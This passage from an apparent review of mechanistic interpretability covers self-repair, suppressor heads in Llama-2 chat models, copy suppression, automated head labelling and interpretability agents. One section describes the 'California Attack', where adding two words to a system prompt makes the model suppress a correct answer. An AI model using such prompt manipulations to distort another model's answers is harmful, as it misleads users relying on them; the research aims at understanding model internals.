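The first term is the repair, and it can matter even when the ratio is close to 1. A ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 between two words' logits by 0.2, which is a good part of what a single head contributes. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on 100% when it was replaced with zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, rescaling can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap extreme values to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

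They traced another part to individual neurons that perform erasure. When they removed a head from Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often compensated for at least 10% of the loss. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. The analyst therefore has no fixed list of backup neurons to add to the circuit.

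### Reaction or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts are active all along as counterweights, and that an ablation only releases them. If so, the word "repair" is misleading, because it suggests that something switches on when a component fails.

Their evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict, and the researchers varied the activation of these core neurons in steps instead of deleting it. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation on a statement, −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how far each of 81 later units, mostly neurons and parts of attention heads, supported the correct verdict at each dose. A backup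 that switches on should stay flat and then rise at some point. A standing counterweight should follow a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose.

A negative slope means that the unit's support grows as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads testable with the method followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

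This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these units, though a gentle curve would fit nearly as well as a line. The evidence comes from a single one-token task, and the researchers selected the units for writing words related to truth or falsehood. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures may be compatible, because swapping a neuron's activation for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector the way removing a head often does.

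### Why training spreads a function

It is odd that training would prepare a model for the loss of a component if the intact model never loses one. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training itself might occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful. Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the current vector is a draft of the answer and each layer refines it. Several heads can then do the same job, and a later one does it if the earlier ones have not. Some backup heads in the indirect object circuit copy names on other text, which fits this hypothesis. However, heads with very basic roles, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

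Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause in the training data. Text has hidden structure at several levels: a document has a theme, the theme shapes its passages, and both shape the words. Several passages therefore provide separate evidence about the same theme. If the passages are independent given the theme, Bayes' rule makes their evidence additive:

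log P(theme | passages) = log P(theme) + sum of the evidence from each passage − log P(passages).

The argument then needs two assumptions. The first is that learning to use one source of evidence barely disturbs what the model has learned about another, so training should develop a separate part for each. The second is that each additional piece of evidence changes the output less than the one before, so losing one part has little effect while the others remain.

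To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences with such a hierarchy, and others on sequences with similar surface statistics but no shared theme. Compensation between heads appeared in the first group and was close to zero in the second. The result for whole layers was weak and was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. In larger models, training on an artificial grammar produced the Hydra effect between layers, while training on text with only local word patterns did not.

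The experiments support a link between hierarchical data and redundancy. The theory is less convincing in detail. Under its theorem, removing one such part does not lower the correct word's score on average, but in measurements, real models repair only some of the damage. The theory also does not cover instructions, so it can explain the 35 suppressors only if obeying a prohibition also draws on several sources of evidence.

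Two other recent studies look at how redundancy arises in training. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that redundant components in small transformers had a combined effect about 14 times as large as their separate effects would suggest. It hypothesises that training does not prune them because each one keeps receiving a training signal, even though none is indispensable. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) derives the exact training dynamics of a simplified one-layer model, in which surplus heads add lasting noise unless the attention normalisation suppresses them. Redundancy can therefore also be a drawback, and there is no settled account of why training produces so much of it.

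### What first-order patching avoids and misses

First-order patching holds later components fixed, so they cannot compensate for the component being tested. Most of the self-repair described above therefore does not affect the forbidden fact ranking. Self-repair due to rescaling still does, because the formula recalculates the final scaling factor after each swap.

The ranking omits every indirect contribution. A head that identifies which word the prompt forbids and passes that information to the suppressors gets a score near zero if it contributes nothing directly to the answer. Anything that happens at earlier token positions also scores near zero, because the sum includes only outputs at the last position. In the indirect object circuit, such a ranking would largely miss the S-inhibition heads, although the name movers depend on them.

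Rankings also miss backups that do nothing until another component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score based on the component's activation, gradient and separate effect in the intact model. How much this matters depends partly on how the dispute over counterweights is resolved, because a component that always pushes against another is not dormant.

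### AND-like and OR-like arrangements

Components add their outputs at the final sum. Earlier in the model, a component may need all of its inputs (an AND-like arrangement) or only one of them (an OR-like one). As Heimersheim and Nanda showed, corrupting and restoring can therefore give different results.

Suppose that two components, A and B, pass information about the forbidden word to a suppressor, C, which alone affects the output. The clean run is the competing prompt, where suppression happens, and the corrupted run is the non-competing one. Patching A alone then gives these results, with a purely additive arrangement for comparison:

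| Experiment | AND-like | OR-like | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | Suppression stops | No change | Suppression weakens |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | No change | Suppression appears | Some suppression appears |

The results for B are the same, so either kind of test alone can miss both inputs. The tests detect C every time, because restoring it also restores the information it received from its inputs in the clean run.

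Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR-like arrangements, but they add that real backups are lossy. The backup adds less to the logit than the first component did, so corrupting the first component still visibly changes the logit.

OR-like arrangements also produce circuits that are faithful but incomplete, because a method that favours small circuits will drop one of the two inputs, perhaps almost arbitrarily. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated search repeatedly and got circuits with different connections that did the same job. This is another reason not to give much weight to an exact count of parts.

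### What an analyst can do

When the number of components in a circuit is uncertain, the simplest improvement is to publish the whole curve of performance against circuit size and list suppressing and opposing components separately. Heimersheim and Nanda note that recovering 80% of a behaviour with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. A curve lets readers make that comparison and shows any overshoot that opposing components later cancel.

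Some self-repair is avoidable. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the final vector most, and suggest holding the scaling factor at its original value or patching single paths instead of whole components. They also think self-repair does limited damage to circuit discovery, because a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. An analyst is likely to misjudge the components near the cut-off, and there may be quite a few of these when 35 components contribute.

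To find backups, the analyst can remove the known components first and then see which others have become important. Zhiren Gong and colleagues turned this into a score:

score of a candidate = size of its ablation effect with the main components removed − size of its ablation effect in the intact model.

They tested the score on the indirect object circuit, where the three name movers were the main components and the eight backup name movers were the heads to find. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately, added together. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance, so the score depended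 on which heads were removed.

The top of the ranking still contained many errors. Its average precision was 0.557, on a measure that gives most weight to the highest-ranked candidates and equals 1 for a perfect list. Adding the top-ranked heads to the circuit roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. On eight other models, circuits completed this way outperformed circuits completed with random heads.

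Analysts can handle AND-like and OR-like arrangements by patching in both directions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build one circuit by corrupting and another by restoring, then compare their connections. Connections found only by corrupting belong to AND-like arrangements, those found only by restoring belong to OR-like ones, and those found both ways are additive. The comparison works only if both searches are equally strict. If one has a lower threshold, it will pick up extra additive connections, which the analyst will mistake for AND-like or OR-like ones.

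These methods are harder to apply to the forbidden fact task than to the indirect object task. Zhiren Gong and colleagues' method requires removing a set of main components, which in GPT-2 small consisted of three heads. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the natural choice would be the 35 suppressors. Removing that many at once could push the model well outside its normal states, where Rushing and Nanda warn that its responses become erratic and easy to misread. Removing fewer would disturb the model less but leave most of the suppressors in place, and the analyst would then have to distinguish backups from suppressors that were already active.

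## Explaining what each component does

A ranking shows which components matter, but not how they work. For an attention head, an explanation has to cover both where the head attends (its QK circuit) and what it writes when it attends there (its OV circuit). Tony Wang and colleagues began with the 28 heads among their 35 suppressors because they wanted to follow how information moves between token positions, and only heads move it. These heads differed widely in both respects, and the team names this heterogeneity as an obstacle.

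### Attention and suppression scores

The researchers measured how much of each head's attention goes from the last token position to the forbidden word. The ten strongest suppressor heads gave that word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads.

To see what a head writes, they computed an OV suppression score from its weights, without running any prompts. They fed the embedding of a token *i* into the head's OV circuit, converted the head's output alone into probabilities over the vocabulary, and took the log-odds of each token *j*. If R(*i* → *j*) stands for that log-odds,

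suppression score = average over pairs of different tokens *i* and *j* of [ R(*i* → *i*) − R(*i* → *j*) ].

A negative score means that the head lowers the log-odds of the token it attends to more than those of other tokens. For example, if feeding in "California" gives "California" a log-odds of −12.9 and a typical other token −10.4, the difference is −2.5, so the head strongly suppresses the token it attends to. A head that copies tokens would have a positive score.

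The top ten heads had a mean score of −1.22 (standard deviation 0.80), compared with 0.12 (standard deviation 0.40) for the other heads. On average, then, the important heads attend to the forbidden word and suppress it.

The score uses raw embeddings, but a head in layer 18 never receives these in practice, because 18 earlier layers (the numbering starts at zero) have already added to the vector. A head may therefore suppress words more or less strongly on real prompts than its score indicates.

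### Heads that break the pattern

The averages hide large differences between individual heads. Below, L18H9 means head 9 in layer 18, and rank 0 is the strongest suppressor.

| Model | Head | Rank | Mean attention to the forbidden word | Mean suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | L18H9 | 0 | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | L31H27 | 11 | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | L34H6 | 1 | 40.2% | −2.5 |
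| Llama-2-13b-chat | L39H23 | 2 | 1.04% | −0.5 |

L18H9 fits the simple account well, but L31H27 doesn't. L31H27 gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, so it can hardly copy anything from that position, and its effect must come almost entirely from what it writes when it attends elsewhere. Earlier heads may have already moved information about the forbidden word to other positions, where L31H27, which is in the last layer, picks it up. The two measurements cannot confirm this, because both rest on the assumption that a suppressor works by attending to the word it suppresses.

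The pair in the 13b model is more troubling because the two heads rank next to each other near the top of the list. Heterogeneity therefore also occurs among high-ranked components, not just among weak ones near the cut-off.

The two measurements can also make a head that isn't a suppressor look like one. L19H13 in the 7b model is not among the suppressors, yet it attends to the forbidden word more than L31H27 does and has a more suppressive score. L31H27 gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, so this comparison mostly shows how unusual L31H27 is. Still, an analyst who used these measurements to identify suppressors would wrongly choose L19H13 over L31H27.

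### Why the heads attend to the forbidden word

The top suppressor heads attended most to the word forbidden by the system prompt when it was the correct answer, less when it was a wrong answer of the same type, and least when it was unrelated. If the heads were only finding the forbidden word, we would expect them to attend to it equally whatever it was. Their attention must therefore depend partly on what the model is about to say.

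Tony Wang and colleagues then looked at how the attention builds up as each layer adds information to the vectors, a process they call enrichment. The head's key at the forbidden word and its query at the last position could each depend on what earlier layers have added. The researchers tested each side separately:

- **Keys.** They held the query fixed and computed the key from the forbidden word's vector as it stood after each earlier layer. L18H9 reached its full attention only when the key included the work of those layers.
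- **Queries.** They held the key fixed and computed the query from partly processed vectors at the last position. Enrichment turned out to be essential here too.

Two further experiments tested what the attention depends on. In one, the researchers combined the query from a competing prompt with keys from a non-competing prompt in which a different word was forbidden. In the other, they randomised the position information in the vectors from which the head computes its keys. In both cases, the log-odds of the head's attention correlated strongly with their normal values. The researchers concluded that the attention is not specific to the forbidden word's meaning or position.

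This can be consistent with the finding that the heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer, because a strong correlation across prompts only means that attention is high on the same facts in both conditions. Attention could still be lower overall in one of them. The evidence is easy to misread. An earlier version of the researchers' paper described the heads as favouring correct answers over all other words, a claim they later withdrew as a mistake.

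These experiments show that earlier layers prepare both sides of the match, but not what the layers add or which components add it. Explaining L18H9 fully would mean tracing its inputs back through the model, which first-order patching cannot do. Other heads would each need a new analysis, because attention builds up differently in them. After what they describe as a moderate amount of effort, the researchers had not fully worked out the attention of even one suppressor head. This is evidence that the task is difficult, though a longer project might have got further.

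### The MLP layers

The other seven suppressors, a fifth of the circuit's components, are MLP layers. The team set them aside because there was little earlier work to build on. When the team restored components to undo a case of mistaken suppression, the top three heads accounted for only part of the correction, and four MLP layers accounted for most of the rest.

Leaving out the MLP layers also makes the account of the heads incomplete. An MLP layer at the last position has no direct access to the system prompt, so whatever information it uses to suppress the right word must have reached that position through attention. Some heads may therefore matter mainly for what they supply to MLP layers. An MLP layer also has no attention pattern to inspect, so the analyst would have to find out which of its thousands of neurons are active and what each one adds.

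### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

A much fuller account exists of one suppressing head in a smaller model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name mover heads in the indirect object circuit. Instead of using a single task, they asked what the head does on ordinary web text. Their answer has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
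2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

Part of the evidence comes from the weights. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. To test what the head attends to, the researchers built a query from the direction that represents predicting a given token and compared it with the keys for every token. The given token's own key scored highest 95.72% of the time.

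They then estimated how much of the head's behaviour this explains, by deleting everything else it does. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the contribution of the rest with an average. To compare the resulting predictions with the normal ones, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

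share explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the head's direct effect mean-ablated).

The result was 76.9%. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

The share is 82% when measured by the head's net effect on the model's prediction error, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on each token, regardless of direction. The same restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so the baseline for comparison is well above zero. A stricter test recalculated the head's attention using only the direction that represents predicting the earlier word, and recovered just 25%. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised that to 61%. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when the head suppresses copying,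 or how strongly.

Even so, the result shows that a label drawn from a narrow task may describe only part of what a head does. Earlier studies had accurately described heads of this kind as working against the right name in one task and against repeated sequences in another, but both behaviours are instances of copy suppression. Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair. L10H7 and the other negative head together account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in the indirect object task.

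The suppressors in Llama-2 resemble L10H7 in that they attend more to the forbidden word when the model is already predicting it, and they suppress related words as well. When the word L10H7 attended to was among the ten most suppressed but not at the top, the top one was a close variant, such as "prison" for "prisons", in 90% of cases. Perhaps chat training teaches the model to use existing copy suppression heads to enforce prohibitions. Tony Wang and colleagues report no test of this, and it would not explain L31H27. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in other models, such as GPT-2 medium and the Pythia family, but they do not have a detailed account of how it works there.

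### Answering multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the method on a far larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, the model has to identify the correct answer and find the letter beside it. The researchers studied only the second ability. The 7-billion-parameter version lacks it and scored 26% when answering by letter, about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%.

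They found 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, that together supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. The heads fell roughly into four groups according to where they attend from the last token position:

| Group | Where the heads attend |
|---|---|
| Correct letter heads | The letter beside the correct answer |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally |
| Single letter heads | Mostly one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct |
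| Amplification heads | The last few tokens, perhaps to strengthen information already there |

The boundaries between the groups are blurred, and this mixture is itself an example of heterogeneity. Most single-letter heads behave the same way whatever the correct answer is, so none of them could answer the questions alone. An ability that looks general may therefore rest partly on components that are not. The MLP layers were just as uneven. Most made one or two letters much more likely when those were correct, but did little for the others or even made them less likely. The researchers did not look inside these layers.

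The researchers concentrated on the correct letter heads. Earlier heads, which they call content gatherers, move information from the text of the correct answer to the last position. The correct letter heads use this information to form a query, attend to the matching letter and raise that letter's logit. The researchers could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without loss on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the correct corner.

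This suggested that the heads represent something like "the *n*th item in a list", in which case the labels themselves should not matter. To test the idea, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and measured how well the compressed queries and keys still worked:

- Changing the punctuation between answers, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- Replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, left only a third to a half of the benefit.
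- With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The model itself did poorly on these prompts, and a brief check suggested that the heads paid the numbers almost no attention.

The heads therefore rely partly on a general signal for list position and partly on one specific to the familiar letters. The researchers wrote short pseudocode for these heads, with variable names such as "item_nums", but warned that the names are correct only to a first approximation. A reader could not use the code to predict what the model would do with answers labelled 1, 2, C and D. They conclude that code-like descriptions are suitable for describing a circuit roughly, but that detailed predictions probably require the original linear algebra.

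### Labelling heads automatically

Lieberum and colleagues also remarked that the work was laborious. Since then, several groups have tried to automate it, and some of their methods need only the model's weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, treat the OV circuit as a table of scores for how strongly the head promotes each token *t* when it attends to each token *s*. To check whether a head maps countries to capitals, they count how often the correct capital is among the highest-scoring tokens for a country. If this happens for at least 15% of the country-capital pairs, they assign the head that relation. They look for suppression in the same way, using the lowest scores.

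They tested 20 relations in six models and found that the labels had predictive value. Removing the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Between 20% and 36% of the labelled heads suppressed at least one relation. Many heads also served relations from more than one broad category, such as grammar and factual knowledge. The share was 38% of the labelled heads in GPT-2 XL, but only 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

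A fixed list of relations can miss some of what heads do. Elhelo and Geva therefore also gave GPT-4o the strongest pairs for each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B and asked it to describe any pattern. It offered a description for 62% of the heads. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with it about whether there was a pattern. However, this method covers only what a head writes and leaves out the QK circuit, where Tony Wang and colleagues got stuck.

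Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, work on that missing half. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and had it write a Python program that predicts the attention from the text alone. To score a program, they compared the predicted and real attention weights:

overlap = sum of the smaller of the two weights at each pair of positions / sum of the larger.

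The best available programs had an average overlap of roughly 60% to 80%, depending on the model. Producing 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, cost about $150. Because programs can run, the researchers could also use them in place of the model's real attention. They replaced 30% to 40% of the heads this way without a significant loss on question-answering tests.

Many of these heads are easy cases, so this explains less than a third of the model. A large share attend mainly to the first token of the text, which often means that they are doing very little. Deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The programs are also not very specific to their heads. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for some other head fitted better than the head's own. A program that predicts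 where a head attends also does not explain what the head writes.

Some studies sort heads into a fixed set of roles instead. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) trains a classifier to match heads with functions drawn from human reasoning, and concludes that language models organise reasoning much as people do. The matches are weak evidence for this, since the categories came from human cognition. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns heads to three roles in logic problems: splitting, transmission and fact retrieval. All three roles appear in every model tested, but the number of heads in each depends on the prompt. Qwen3-8B had 66 splitting heads with one ordering of the prompt and 116 with another. Such a label describes what a head does on certain prompts and may not be a fixed property of the head.

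### Agents that run their own experiments

A more ambitious approach is to have a language model do the analyst's job. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 a set of standard tools, including activation patching. For each component of a known circuit, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a description. On six published circuits, its descriptions often but not consistently agreed with those of human experts. The agent did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one go.

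The researchers came to doubt the comparison because Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human labels were also doubtful, so an agent could lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. For example, earlier work had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but across 150 pieces of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

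In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known algorithms, so the correct role of each component is documented. Their agent chose the right one of five broad roles for 67% to 79% of components, depending on which language model it used. Always guessing the most common role would score 44%. The agent's written descriptions were less reliable, scoring between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

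The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses from what they observed, and most failures came later, when the agent had to test them. Some of its test plans were incomplete, and some of its code didn't run. These circuits are also tiny, averaging about two components each. A more realistic trial covered ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The agent explained eight correctly when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, it got six right and three partly right. Newer models may well do better, but addition has clear intermediate steps to look for, and it is less obvious what would count as a correct description of L31H27.

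### How much evidence a label needs

Whoever proposes a label, it needs testing. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, argues that the usual tests can all succeed while the label is still wrong. The study covers three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers. It distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head:

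- Removing the head harms the task.
- A simple classifier can read task information from the head's output.
- Restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Moving the head's output to a different prompt carries the supposed function with it.

One head in Qwen2.5-7B that looked as if it might represent which operation to perform on clock times was instead carrying general context from the prompt. It had looked like a candidate because removing it together with four others harmed the task, the selected heads contained readable task information, and restoring its output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but output from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338, so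 the head was not carrying the instruction to add.

None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred a function cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not rule out that such heads exist. The method recovered a known, reusable signal when the prompt left the task open, but Quirke ran no equivalent check for prompts that explicitly asked for a different operation. A function spread over several heads or MLP layers could also fail the test.

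The study found that heads chosen for the same task differed in these newer chat models too. In one set of five, some mattered while the model processed the prompt and others while it produced the answer.

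## Finding the rules of thumb that components follow, and where they fail

A description of a component can fit every prompt in a dataset and still be wrong. In the competing prompts of the forbidden fact task, the correct answer appears only as the forbidden word. A head that suppresses the forbidden word will therefore look the same as one that follows a heuristic, or rule of thumb, of suppressing whatever word it attends to. To find out which rule a head follows, the analyst needs a prompt on which the two rules give different results.

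### The California Attack

Tony Wang and colleagues built such a prompt by searching for the words that attract the suppressor heads most. They found that head L27H29 of Llama-2-7b-chat attends strongly to "California" even when the prompt forbids some other word. When they asked the question about the Golden Gate Bridge and forbade the unrelated word "floor", the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When they added two words to the system prompt, so that it described "an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. They named this the California Attack.

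To check that the suppressors caused the error, they replaced the most important suppressors' outputs with those from the run without the two extra words. The paper gives the probabilities below, but not the log-odds or shares, which are calculated from the probabilities.

| Prompt or intervention | Probability of "California" | Log-odds (base 10) | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
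| "floor" forbidden | 96.3% | 1.42 | |
| "from California" added | 17.7% | −0.67 | 0% |
| Top suppressor head restored | 37.3% | −0.23 | 21% |
| Top three heads restored | 59.9% | 0.17 | 40% |
| Top three heads and top four MLP layers restored | 94.3% | 1.22 | 91% |

The fall of 2.08 divides the odds of "California" by about 120. That would have passed the team's 100-fold filter for an effective prohibition, even though the prompt never forbids the word.

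The share of the error that the heads account for depends on the scale used to measure it. In probability, the three heads recover 54% of the loss and the MLP layers another 44%. In log-odds, the heads recover 40% and the MLP layers about 50%.

The error looks a lot like the copy suppression found in GPT-2 small, since "California" has already appeared in the prompt and the model is about to output it. If the suppressors in Llama-2 work this way, a prohibition may matter mainly because it puts the word into the prompt. Removing the prohibition but keeping "from California" would test this directly. The heads would need no instruction to suppress "California" if it still became unlikely, but if it stayed likely, some part of the model must detect the prohibition.

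The same two words also made the 13b model fail. Before the change, it gave "California" 93.91%. Afterwards, its top answer was "Sure thing!", at 47.52%. A variant that described the assistant as "to Trump" worked for a question about the 45th president of the United States.

Predicting what the model will say instead is harder. The researchers' best guess is that the 7b model gives its second most likely answer, which was indeed "San Francisco" in their own setup. But a copy of the model on a public hosting service answered "Bay", and could also answer "San Francisco" when the forbidden word was "cat". They suspect small differences in how the prompt is put together explain the discrepancy, and they describe the attacks as finicky.

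### The dispute over the attack

In their public write-up, the researchers took the attack as a sign that word suppression in Llama-2 has no short, faithful explanation, since any faithful one would have to account for quirks like this. They connected this conclusion with computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to predict some systems is to run them.

A commenter instead saw the attack as evidence of progress in explaining the model. The team had studied where the heads attend, formed a hypothesis about the heuristic they follow, and used it to predict an error that nobody had seen. Finding a heuristic that the model uses helps explain the model, even if the heuristic is faulty.

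The researchers answered that this depends on what "understanding" means. They agreed that the analysis had worked if understanding means being able to predict some non-trivial part of the model's behaviour. But they still saw the attack as evidence against understanding in the sense of a description that always predicts the most likely next token and fits into a 100-page paper. The attack works only in some cases, and they did not believe that 100 pages could hold the rule for telling which ones.

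The commenter had also relied on a claim that the researchers have since withdrawn, that the heads favour correct answers over all other words. That claim made the attack look like a deduction from a general rule, but the researchers had built it from an exhaustive search for the embeddings that each head attends to most. They still stand by a weaker claim, that some heads push down anything they attend to and that a prompt can make them attend to the wrong word. This somewhat weakens the commenter's argument, because a search requires less insight than a deduction. But the researchers searched the model's internal parts, and someone who saw only the model's answers would have had little reason to try "from California".

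The commenter seems right on the narrower point. The attack refutes only one short account, that these heads suppress the forbidden word. Another account, that they suppress a word that the prompt mentions and the model is about to say, is just as short and predicts the error. The attack's irregularity is better evidence for the researchers' view, but they base their claim of irregularity on their impression from trying prompts. A success rate over many facts would be more convincing.

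### Prohibitions that fail in the other direction

The California Attack makes a model suppress a word it is allowed to use. Rana studied the opposite error in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the model says a forbidden word, and traced where failures diverge from successes. On prompts where the word was very likely to begin with, failures and successes looked the same until about layer 22 of 28.

In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The MLP layer raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, so it accounted for more of the difference between successes and failures. These sizes are only a rough guide because they are raw logits, and a component that raises many words equally doesn't change the probabilities.

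Rana then replaced the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, with its value from a run without the prohibition. In successes this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, as one would expect if the suppression happens in the late layers. In failures it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition must have made the word more likely in at least some of those runs. Adding the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

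An analyst who averaged over all the prompts would find a set of components that suppress the forbidden word, but that finding would be wrong for many of the prompts.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In the forbidden fact task, researchers found a heuristic in some heads but could not list all the heuristics or explain how they combine. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, came much closer for simple arithmetic. They studied four pretrained models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226-68=", where each number, including the answer, is a single token.

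Activation patching gave a circuit with a simple outline. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. To score the circuit, the researchers divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token and then normalised the result:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated).

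The average over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division was 0.96, but this does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of arithmetic problems right. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the model would give the wrong answer, yet the ratio before normalising would still be 0.95.

Nikankin and colleagues then looked inside the MLP layers and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. Many responded to patterns a person can recognise. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as "226-68=" (158), and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a range of values for one of the two numbers, or to a remainder, such as whether the first number is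 even.

None of these rules performs a subtraction, but together they can single out an answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates. If another favours even results, both neurons favour 16 of these. If a third favours results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, all three favour only 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron that favours a narrower range could single out one of them. In the model, the rules add to logits instead of ruling numbers out, so the model can give the answer with the most support even if some rules don't favour it. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

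To see how many neurons fit this description, the researchers compared the prompts that activate each neuron most with the prompts that each type of heuristic picks out. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, the neuron counted as an example of that heuristic. This classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The figure depends on the researchers' own list of heuristics, and with many ranges and remainders to choose from, some matches may be loose. Two ablation tests give better evidence:

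- **Removing one heuristic.** Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts it applies to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less.
- **Removing the heuristics for one prompt.** The researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to a given sum and removed the neurons that fitted them best. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed equally many neurons belonging to heuristics that don't apply.

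Removing one type does limited damage because several unrelated heuristics support each answer, so this redundancy resembles the one among attention heads.

The account explains errors less well. The researchers compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They had suspected that too few heuristics applied to the failures, but on average more neurons applied to the failures than to the successes. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was only slightly lower in the failures. So the analysis identifies which neurons matter for a sum, but it doesn't help much in predicting which sums the model will get wrong.

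### Heuristics inside digit circuits

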